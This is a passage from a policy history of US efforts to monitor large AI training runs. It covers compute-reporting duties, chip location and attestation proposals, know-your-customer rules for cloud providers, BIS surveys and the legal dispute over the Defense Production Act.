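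The government might learn of a secret training run if an employee came forward, or if the company released the model and outsiders estimated its training compute, as Epoch AI did for Grok-3. A company could avoid the second risk by keeping the model for its own use. Self-reporting works for honest developers, even those that are careless about safety. In 2023, most of the companies able to afford a run of 10^26 operations may have been honest, but the order gave the government no independent way to check.

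### Hardware research after the order

The researchers' public case for putting checks in chips became much more concrete soon after the order. In January 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed in *Secure, Governable Chips*, published by CNAS, that exported datacenter chips have features that would let a government check or limit how buyers used them. Fist and Withers had also co-written the July 2023 advice to the White House. The three argued that chips from the leading companies already had many of the necessary functions, but that these needed to be much harder to tamper with. They asked for a new executive order to set up a NIST-led working group on the subject, so they evidently did not think the October order had dealt with it.

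In the same month, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described two designs in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. Under "offline licensing", a chip would work only while it held a valid digital licence, which its owner would have to renew. Under a "fixed set", a chip could exchange data at high speed only with a particular group of other chips, so buyers could not combine many small purchases into one large cluster. RAND researchers had gone from a line about moon shots in Matheny's testimony to specific designs in nine months. But these designs were for export controls. They would limit what a foreign buyer could do, but would not show what an American developer had trained.

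Kulp was also an author of the 2025 review by Baker and colleagues, which drew on 18 interviews with experts as well as the existing literature. It is a RAND working paper that had not been through formal peer review when it came out. Its other authors include Heim and Brundage, whose earlier work appears throughout this history. They identify six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

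- security features in the AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

The intercepting devices and sensors are the biggest change from Shavit's design. Because they sit outside the chip, inspectors could add some of them to hardware that companies already own, whereas a scheme that relies on the chip's own security may require replacing older chips. Sensors could also help with the owner in the example above, since a verifier could use a power meter to estimate how much computing the cluster did and compare that with what the owner declared. The verifier would still have to find out whether the chips were training a model or serving customers.

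Baker and colleagues saw a plausible way around every difficulty they identified, but many of the devices had not yet been built or seriously tested against attack. They called for pilot schemes and for security specialists to try to break each proposal. Their list of unsolved problems included detecting code and data that an owner designed to fool a verifier who repeats only part of a training run. Shavit had left much the same problem open in 2023.

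The researchers set a very high standard because they wanted methods that would work against a government determined to hide what it was doing. A domestic regulator could probably manage with less, since it can fine companies, question their staff and search their premises with a warrant. But by the end of 2026, the experiments were still small. Kulp's later work with Gargiulo on electric current, for example, used a single H200 chip.

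The part of this research that has come closest to American law is the simplest: finding out where a chip is.

### The Chip Security Act

On 8 May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill behind this change, the *Chip Security Act* (Cotton, 2025). It would make Commerce require a location check on advanced AI chips before export. Republican congressman Bill Huizenga sponsored the House version. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporters needed to be confident their chips would not reach the Chinese military. His committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

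One way to check a chip's location is to have it exchange signals with a server in a known place. The server sends a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. No signal can travel faster than light, so:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Signals in real networks are slower, so the true distance is usually much less. An owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer without stealing the key or moving the chip. The method is therefore suitable for confirming that a chip is still near its approved site, but not for checking what the chip is computing.

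Legislators gave Commerce more time and more discretion as the bill progressed. In June 2026, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) offered a revised text for inclusion in the annual defence bill. It differs from the original in several ways:

| | Cotton, May 2025 | Huizenga, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What the check must establish | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern |
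| Methods named for further study | Resistance to tampering, workload verification, changing how illegally acquired chips work | Resistance to tampering |
| Stronger checks after the study | Commerce must require those it considers appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Record of each exported chip's location and user | Optional | Optional |
| Waiver | None | Possible if the checks would unduly burden US competitiveness and other conditions apply |

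"Workload verification" means checking what a chip is being used for, so it was the part of the bill closest to Shavit's design. Even in 2025, Cotton proposed only that Commerce study it, and only for exported chips. The term no longer appears in Huizenga's text, although Commerce could still study workload verification under a general clause about other methods.

The 2026 text also left out Matheny's idea of slowing chips down remotely. It states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. It also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that would need physical changes to the hardware. Companies could therefore meet the requirement with software or firmware, avoiding some of the delay and expense that hardware checks would have involved in 2023.

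Huizenga's amendment uses "attestation" differently from Shavit, who meant a cryptographic statement from the chip. The amendment would let a company headquartered in the United States, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, state periodically that all its chips are accounted for. The company would have to certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of them. Commerce could accept this instead of location signals, so even a law on tracking chips might rely partly on self-reporting.

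On-site audits are another option. Laiba Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits. An owner who knew when the auditors were coming could move chips in or out beforehand. The criticism is sound, and Shavit chose random inspections for a similar reason. Commerce could fix this in the detailed rules. Rehman also calculates that stronger checks might not be required until about four years after the bill becomes law, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and two more to act.

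The amendment would not apply any requirement to chips in the United States, which is its most important limit for monitoring training runs. The order's reporting duties fell mainly on American developers, who do much of their training in American datacenters, so even if the order were still in force, the Chip Security Act would not help Commerce check their reports.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

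The Chip Security Act gained support in November 2026, amid allegations that a Singapore-based Nvidia customer had helped restricted chips reach China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a push by both parties to add it to the defence bill, along with other measures on chip exports. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) cites unnamed sources who said that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. They also said that the measures had changed little in the negotiations. As of 4 December, the final text was not public and Congress had yet to pass the defence bill. The act was still likely to become law, given Scott's reported approval and Congress's record of passing a defence bill every year for half a century.

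The industry's claim that tracking might be infeasible had weakened by then. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's report on his interview with *MIT Technology Review* adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the answer, so his account alone would not settle whether tracking is feasible.

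Nvidia's product is stronger evidence. On 30 November the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), a program on the customer's servers collects data about the chips and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the software also uses cryptographic attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. Brundage and his co-authors complained in 2020 that AI chips lacked comparable security features. Chipmakers have since added some of them, largely because customers want them for cybersecurity.

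According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software covers more than 100,000 chips. xAI announced about that many for a single cluster in 2024. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. It has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse, or when the requirement will start. Because the software runs on the customer's own servers, a smuggler could switch it off. Nvidia would then know that a chip had stopped reporting, but not where it had gone.

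Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act put into practice a small part of what Shavit proposed, namely knowing where chips are and whether they are what their owners claim. Neither requires a record of what the chips have trained. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, since a company can rent computing power in another country without importing any chips.

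## Why were cloud providers to report only foreign customers?

Many AI developers train on hardware rented from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. To bill their customers, these companies need to know who is renting, which chips they have and for how many hours. Researchers therefore saw cloud companies as a possible second source of information on large training runs. If a developer told the government that it had trained nothing above 10^26 operations, the billing records could support the claim or cast doubt on it.

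An H100 working at 10^15 operations per second does 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour. A run at the order's threshold would therefore take at least:

10^26 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18) ≈ 28 million chip-hours

Billing records are better at ruling out a large training run than at proving one. Reaching the order's threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million H100-hours at 40% of the chip's peak 16-bit speed. A customer that rented only 10 million H100-hours cannot have trained a model above the threshold on them, even at the faster 8-bit rate. A bill for 100 million hours doesn't prove that the customer trained such a model, since it may have spent most of those hours running finished models.

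### Egan and Heim's scheme

In its May 2023 report *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, Microsoft called for know-your-customer rules in AI. Such rules already require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious activity to the government. Fist and colleagues, and later Alstott, wanted similar checks on anyone using large amounts of compute. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), published in October, the month of the order, set out how the checks might work.

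Their scheme would apply mainly to cloud companies with enough AI chips to exceed a compute threshold, and they expected only a few large firms to meet that condition. They left open whether to include companies that train on their own machines. The threshold would be a total number of operations, starting at about the number used to train GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2, which was lower than the order's threshold. Government and industry would review it regularly.

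A customer who wants thousands of chips usually has to ask in advance and negotiate with the sales team, so Egan and Heim thought providers would normally know about a large run before it started. When a provider couldn't predict how much computing a customer would use, it would keep a running total, with warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the identity checks would lose access.

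For those checks, the provider would collect the customer's registration documents, tax number and directors' names. It would identify the people who ultimately owned or controlled the company, record their nationalities and home addresses, and compare the information with government registers. The customer would have to explain in general terms what it wanted the chips for, and the provider might also look into anyone the customer re-rented them to.

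Most customers would not appear in any report to the government. The provider would keep records on them and report only those that matched a "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim suggested several possible warning signs, including:

- a place on a US sanctions or export control list
- strong links to a country of concern, for example through owners or directors
- funding from an unclear source
- a request for much more compute than developers typically use for the leading models

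An American company planning an unusually large run could show the last of these signs.

The government could then direct the provider to pause or end a customer's access. Egan and Heim also wanted Commerce to require a licence for rentals above the threshold to anyone on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. They preferred this to relying on controls over chip sales alone, because a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, but nobody can recall a chip once it has gone abroad. If the government later made safety practices compulsory, providers could also refuse large amounts of compute to developers that had not adopted them.

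Providers would do this using chip-hours, chip types and the way the chips are networked, which they generally know from the customer's order. They would not look at the customer's code or data. But a provider would often have to rely on the customer to say whether it was training a model. Total usage may also be two to four times what the final training run needs, because developers run experiments first. Egan and Heim hoped that measurements of network traffic, or proofs of training like the one Shavit was looking for, would eventually help.

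Customers might also split a project among several providers, none of which would see the total. People split their transactions in a similar way when American banks had to report those of more than $10,000 in a day. Egan and Heim suggested that providers share information to catch this, possibly with a cryptographic method that reveals only the entries their lists have in common, though competition law might hinder this. They also warned against weak enforcement. Regulators did not enforce the banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

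### What sections 4.2(c) and (d) added

The order adopted part of this idea, but only for foreign customers. Section 4.2(c) gave Commerce 90 days to propose regulations for American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers, the companies that rent out computing power over the internet. The regulations would require a provider to report whenever a foreign person did business with it to train a large AI model that could be useful for malicious cyber activity. Each report would have to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

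Many foreign customers rent computing capacity from a foreign reseller, which buys it from an American provider. Section 4.2(c) therefore extended the reporting duty to foreign resellers. They would have to report these training runs to the American provider, which would pass the reports to Commerce and stop supplying any reseller that refused.

Until Commerce chose its own criteria, the reporting rule covered a model if it required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster that met the order's cluster threshold. A foreign customer could therefore use more than 10^26 operations on a smaller cluster without the provider having to report it.

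Section 4.2(d), which had no compute threshold, gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules requiring American providers to make their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign account holders. The resellers would keep each customer's name, address, contact details, means of payment and the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. Commerce could exempt resellers or types of account, for instance where a reseller already followed good security practices.

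Under Section 4.2(a), Commerce had to "require" reports from developers and cluster owners. It only had to "propose regulations" for cloud companies, so they would have no new duties until Commerce had considered public comments and issued a final rule.

### Emergency powers over foreign hackers

Sections 4.2(c) and (d) built on Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. In response to foreign hackers who rented American servers for their attacks, the order (White House, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2021) required Commerce to propose rules that would make IaaS providers verify their foreign customers' identities. Commerce had still not proposed them when Biden signed his order in October 2023.

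Sections 4.2(c) and (d) of the order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The act lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a threat from abroad regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. President Barack Obama had declared such an emergency over malicious cyber activity in April 2015, and later presidents kept it in force. On the day he signed the AI order, Biden wrote to the Speaker of the House that the two sections were further steps to deal with that emergency.

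The cloud rules left out American customers because when an American developer rents chips from an American company, the transaction usually involves no foreign interest for the president to regulate. But the drafters could have tried to use another power, the Defense Production Act, which is not limited to foreigners, to make cluster owners name their largest customers as well.

The 2023 order does not explain why cloud providers were to report only foreign customers. The most likely reason is that officials already had an unfinished programme for identifying foreign hackers and added AI training to it, without meaning it as a check on American developers. Egan and Heim had suggested using the 2021 order behind that programme, Executive Order 13984, for their own scheme, but their paper probably came out too late to have prompted the choice. They note that the administration had already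 committed, in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, to carrying out the 2021 order.

As a result, Commerce had no second source to check an American developer's reporting against. Suppose a cloud company rented a cluster of 120,000 H100s to a developer in California, and the developer trained a model using more than 10^26 operations without reporting it. The cloud company would have had to report the cluster's location and total computing power, but not the customer. If the developer had been French, the proposed cloud rules would have required the cloud company to report the customer and the training run.

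A duty to report domestic customers would have filled only part of this gap. Google, Meta and xAI train models in their own datacenters, so no separate provider could report on them. Microsoft was OpenAI's main provider but also a major investor in it, so it had a reason not to cause trouble for OpenAI. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, providers would have reported only high-risk cases, so even then Commerce would not have received a figure for every large American run. But providers would have kept records of the other cases, which an investigator could have compared with what developers reported.

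### The proposed rule of January 2024

On 29 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that combined the identity checks from 2021 with the new reports on AI training. It covered American providers and their foreign resellers. American resellers also counted as providers, according to JD Supra's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024), and each provider would need a written programme for identifying customers, based on the risks it faced.

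The proposal defined IaaS as a service that gives customers basic computing resources, such as processing or storage, on which they can run software of their choice. The definition included free trials, as Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) points out. It also included services that have little to do with training AI, such as content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their users.

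A provider would have to report a foreign customer that used its service to train a large model capable of helping with malicious cyber activity. The report would be due within 15 days of the transaction, or of the provider learning about it. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) notes that the Secretary of Commerce could also prohibit or set conditions on dealings with customers from certain foreign jurisdictions.

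Cloud providers faced potentially much larger penalties than the $10,000 maximum fine for developers. Violating rules under the emergency powers statute can bring a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. For a $70 million training run, the penalty would be $140 million. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

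Before Commerce stopped accepting comments on 29 April, lawyers who advised technology companies had raised concerns about the rule's cost and scope. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues called the identity checks "comprehensive and potentially burdensome" and urged companies to study the broad definition of IaaS. That definition made some sense for catching hackers, who can do damage with a small server, but it was far broader than necessary for finding the few customers able to train a model with 10^26 operations.

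Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* notes that providers would also have to decide which customers might be training a reportable model. This is a serious problem because a provider that respects its customers' privacy can count their chip-hours but can't see what they are running. It would have to question them or risk a penalty for guessing wrong.

Egan and Heim had also warned that if the United States acted alone, customers who cared most about privacy might move to providers in countries with fewer rules. A foreign company training a valuable model would have an obvious reason to do so. American customers would be inconvenienced too, because a provider has to ask all its customers who they are before it can tell which are foreign.

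BIS does not appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn the proposal. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an online record of federal rules, lists no final version, though this is weak evidence because the site's records are incomplete. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training but not the older instruction, in Executive Order 13984, to verify foreign customers. A White House notice of March 2026 extending the cyber emergency still lists Executive Order 13984 as one of the measures against it. BIS could therefore still finalise the identity-check rules, but the proposal seems to have been dormant since 2024.

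### Chinese companies and rented chips

Members of Congress were more concerned about Chinese companies, which could not buy the most advanced American chips but could rent them in other countries. A July 2023 House bill would have banned support for such rentals to China and Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because they thought American cloud companies would lose business while China built up its own computing capacity or found it elsewhere.

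Later bills would give BIS more discretion. The Remote Access Security Act would let it control foreigners' use of American chips over a network, as it controls exports of the chips themselves. BIS would decide which chips, countries and uses to restrict, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). An earlier version was introduced in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House took up a new version on 12 January 2026 (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026) and passed it by 369 votes to 22 (Mondaq, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*).

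The Senate had not passed the bill by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from IAPS, a think tank that supports the idea, argues that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on rented chips without waiting for the Senate. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that the receiving datacenter will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

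The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies speed by bits, as the 2022 export rule did, with speed in trillions of operations per second. For H100s at 16 bits, this comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 758 chips

That many H100s would need over ten years to perform 10^26 operations at 40% of their peak speed, so the rule covers customers far too small to interest the drafters of the 2023 order. The rule also counts linked datacenters together, which the order does not.

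Know-your-customer checks serve a different purpose here than in Egan and Heim's scheme. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign datacenter checks its customers and their owners. If the datacenter won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. The checks therefore help decide who may receive or use chips, but they don't give Commerce regular reports on who is training which models.

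The rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed the extra authority. But BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited such rentals to Chinese companies since October 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). That position is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice.

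Congress may soon act to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas datacenters. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act, which has provisions to do this, is one of the chip measures that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. It was not yet law as of 4 December 2026. Neither those provisions nor the November rule would give Commerce a cloud provider's record of what an American developer had used.

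## How did self-reporting work before the order was revoked?

Without records from cloud companies, Commerce had to rely on what American developers told it. The order gave the department until 28 January 2024 to start the reporting, and BIS sent developers a compulsory survey on 26 January. It used an existing regulation for surveys of defense-related industries, so it didn't have to write a new rule and wait for public comments.

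### The January 2024 survey

Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, announced the survey that same Friday at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. According to the news report *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, she said companies would have to tell Commerce "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data. Her description went further than the order, which covered only models above its thresholds. A single survey also can't cover every new model, because companies can only report what they have done or planned when they answer it. Raimondo did not say what the government would do with the information.

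BIS said in the Federal Register that September that it had sent the survey to "companies identified as developing or planning to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, but it did not disclose how many there were, who they were or how it had identified them. By this description, the survey would not have gone to developers that BIS did not know about, or to companies that owned a huge cluster but developed no models, although the order covered those cluster owners.

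The survey regulation on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) website requires companies that receive a survey to answer completely and on time. They can't give totals where BIS has asked for details, or withhold answers because of a confidentiality agreement with a customer. Surveys typically include a section in which a company official certifies that the answers are complete and correct to the best of their knowledge. If a company doesn't answer, BIS can issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it.

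BIS may exempt a company that has been in business for less than a year. The exemption is reasonable for most industries, but a well-funded AI company could plan a very large training run in its first year. The regulation also lets BIS inspect a company's records and premises. There is no public sign that it inspected anyone over the AI survey.

### What officials disclosed about the answers

On 29 January the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that developers of the most powerful systems now had to share their safety test results with Commerce. Section 4.2 did not set a safety standard for those systems, although Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies "need to meet that bar" (Carrier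 Management, 2024).

Nine months later, the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) gave the most informative account of the answers. At least some companies had reported to the department on the main subjects: the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models, and their large computing clusters. The department did not say whether any planned run exceeded 10^26 operations, what the tests had found, or whether officials had challenged any of the answers.

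BIS estimated in September 2024 that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The range is strangely wide for an agency that had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. BIS may have kept it vague to protect the respondents, since an exact count of one or two would have made them easy to identify.

By regulation, BIS treats every answer to its surveys as confidential. The agency's head can release one only after deciding that keeping it secret would be against the interest of national defense. Anyone who wilfully discloses an answer without that decision faces a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, the same as a company that wilfully refuses to respond.

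Secrecy protected the companies, but it also prevented outsiders from informally checking the reports to Commerce. Epoch AI and others could otherwise have compared the reports with their own estimates of training compute, which are based on public information, and a rival company's engineers might have noticed an implausible claim about a cluster.

### The proposal for quarterly reports

On 9 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a permanent system in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), which called the January survey a "pilot". BIS published the draft rule in the Federal Register two days later and accepted comments until 11 October.

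Under the draft, companies would have had to report without waiting for BIS to send a survey. The duty would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. It would also have applied to universities and research centres that crossed a threshold.

A company would have emailed BIS on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to reply to any request for clarification, though it could have asked for more time.

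After notifying BIS of a single large training run, a company would have had to write to it again for each of the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing to report.

The questions would have covered the order's three subjects (training activities, model weights and red-team results). They would also have covered a fourth subject, any other information about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. BIS listed this fourth subject among those that section 4.2(a)(i) "mandates", but it isn't in the order. Including it would have let BIS ask for almost anything relevant, perhaps including records of how a company had used its chips.

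Because companies would have filed notices every three months, each covering the next six months, a run planned well in advance would have appeared in two notices before it began. But a company that decided on a run on 20 April and finished it by 10 July would not have had to report it until 15 July, or answer BIS's questions until at least a few weeks after that. Few companies plan such an expensive run so quickly, but one that wanted to avoid advance reporting could have claimed that it had. The draft also did not require a company to wait for BIS's questions before it started training.

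The draft regulation raised the networking threshold for clusters from 100 gigabits per second to 300, which would have excluded an owner with 200-gigabit links who had to report under the order. BIS gave no reason for the change. The draft also dropped the condition that a cluster be in a single datacenter, which should have brought more owners in. But it referred to "data center networking", so an owner with machines at several sites could have argued that the links between them did not count.

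The draft cleared up one ambiguity by measuring a cluster's speed "without sparsity". Some AI chips can work about twice as fast if half the numbers in certain calculations are zeros, and manufacturers often advertise the higher speed. If that speed had counted, about 25,000 H100s working with 8-bit numbers would have reached the threshold, instead of about 50,000. But BIS did not specify whether to use the speed for 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, which makes as much difference. BIS left models trained on biological sequences to a separate survey.

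### Could BIS have caught a false report?

BIS could have compared each answer with the others and asked about any that did not fit together. To catch a consistent lie, it would have needed information from somewhere else:

| What the company would report | What could expose a false answer | What the draft provided |
|---|---|---|
| A current or planned training run | Records of chip use, cloud bills or power consumption | Follow-up questions |
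| A large cluster | A site visit or chipmakers' sales records | Follow-up questions |
| Security and possession of model weights | A site visit or a security test by outsiders | Follow-up questions |
| Red-team results | The government's own tests of the model | Follow-up questions |
| Nothing to report | Any of these, if BIS knew where to look | Nothing |

The draft did not set up any inspections. It was weakest for the case in the last row of the table. A company that had never given notice would not even have had to confirm that it had nothing to report, so BIS would have had no statement to question.

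Red-team results were the easiest part to check. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to collaborate on testing, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. By October the institute had begun testing major new models before their release. If it found that a model was good at hacking and the developer had reported the opposite, BIS would have had a good reason to ask why. But the agreements were voluntary and separate from the survey, and it is not publicly known whether BIS and the institute ever compared their results. Testing a finished model also doesn't reveal how much compute was used to train it.

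The draft had no penalties of its own. The survey regulation lets BIS subpoena someone who has failed to answer a survey or another request, but a company that had never given notice would not have received a request. BIS would have had to rely on the Act's small penalties for wilful violations, or on Section 706, which lets the government ask a court to order compliance. The company could have kept training while the government sought that order.

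### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Biden required the AI reports under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. Section 705 lets the president demand information "in his discretion" to administer the Act. In 2003, Congress added a sentence confirming that this power covers studies of how well American industry can support the national defense. Biden did not use the Act's best-known powers, which let the president pay for more production of essential goods and make companies put defense orders ahead of other customers.

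Republican congressman Jay Obernolte challenged Raimondo about this at a budget hearing in June 2024. He argued that the Act was for securing munitions in wartime and that AI developers had "nothing to do with our defense supply chain", according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), which sides with him. Raimondo answered that defense now depended on technologies such as AI, semiconductors and drones, "not tanks and missiles". The foundation objects that the government was not trying to increase AI production and had no shortage to fix.

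Neither side's argument was very good. A shortage may matter if the president wants to direct production, but the government doesn't need one to ask questions under section 705. Congress has also widened the Act well beyond wartime to include energy, emergency preparations and critical infrastructure. Raimondo explained why AI matters to defense but not why section 705 allowed these particular questions.

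The fullest case against the order comes from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. In *Executive Orders on AI*, Mehra (2025) argues that presidents have used the Defense Production Act for physical goods and for emergencies that had arrived or were foreseeable, whereas Biden was worried about speculative harms from a technology that was not in short supply. She accepts that he "plausibly" derived the disclosure rules from section 705, but reads it as covering only information that serves the Act's purposes. She thinks the order had more to do with preparing future regulation.

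Mehra cites *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* for support. In that case, a federal appeals court reviewed an order President Bill Clinton had issued under a different law, and required a clear connection between the order and the statute's purpose. She also raises the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find that Congress gave an agency power over matters of great economic or political significance unless it did so clearly.

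Her argument about purpose is weaker than it looks, because the passages she quotes about discrimination, labelling AI content and displaced workers come from the order's general introduction and principles. Section 4.2 has a narrower aim, and BIS explained in detail how it related to defense. For example, BIS pointed out that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI. It also argued that the government had to know about dangerous capabilities to prepare for enemies who might use the same models.

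The major questions argument depends partly on cost. Mehra writes that dollar figures were "not readily available", but four months earlier BIS had estimated that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. At $300 an hour, that would be $1.5 million, about 2% of the computing cost of one run at the threshold. The estimate may be too low, but even ten times as much would be small for this industry. Mehra also warns of delays to AI products, but the draft did not require companies to wait before training or releasing a model.

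Defenders could point out that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had surveyed industry under the Act for years, and that the idea of extending these surveys to advanced technology predated the order. BIS's *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2015) set out its policies and procedures long before anyone proposed using them for AI training. In February 2023, eight months before the order, Senator Warner's office (2023) published a letter asking Raimondo to name the five most critical high-technology sectors that she could survey under the Act.

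But the quarterly system would have differed from an ordinary survey. BIS uses surveys to study an industry, and it assures companies on its survey page that any forecasts they give are "speculative and for aggregate, statistical purposes". Under the draft, which set no end date, BIS would have tracked individual companies' plans for individual training runs. Critics could also have quoted Buchanan, who said the purpose was to make sure AI was safe for the public. That sounds more like product regulation than a study of defense suppliers.

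No court appears to have ruled on the question. The January survey would probably have survived a challenge because it closely resembled what the 2003 amendment allows. The quarterly reports would have been harder to defend, especially after the Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that courts should no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists that ruling and the major questions doctrine among the obstacles to updating such rules. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the reports but urged Congress to authorise them explicitly, which would have settled most of the dispute.

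### Trade secrets and small developers

Senator Cruz was worried about who would see the reports. In a July 2024 letter to Raimondo (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he wrote that some officials who might receive companies' proprietary data had close ties to the largest AI companies. One of his examples was Paul Christiano of the AI Safety Institute, who had led a research team at OpenAI. Cruz did not show that anyone had misused data.

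Officials who leak companies' answers can go to prison. That should deter deliberate leaks, but it doesn't stop hackers, and an official who later joins an AI company would still remember a rival's training plans. BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, but under its draft, companies would email their notices, including those about planned training runs.

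Cruz also repeated a warning that the order would stifle new companies. For general models, this is hard to believe, since only companies that could afford the largest training runs or clusters had to report. If 15 of them shared the 5,000 hours equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year on reporting.

The objection would have grown stronger if BIS had kept the same threshold while computing got cheaper. BIS expected more companies to cross the thresholds as AI advanced, though it noted that updating the thresholds might limit the increase. The objection was already fair for the lower biology threshold, where a run could cost about $70,000. BIS did not have to address that problem in its draft because it left biology models to another survey.

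Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to any use of compute thresholds. Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, had made a similar point in January, noting that a model could be dangerous without crossing a threshold. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, thought the reporting duty was proportionate because companies were spending billions and their own leaders were warning about superintelligence.

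### The revocation and what followed

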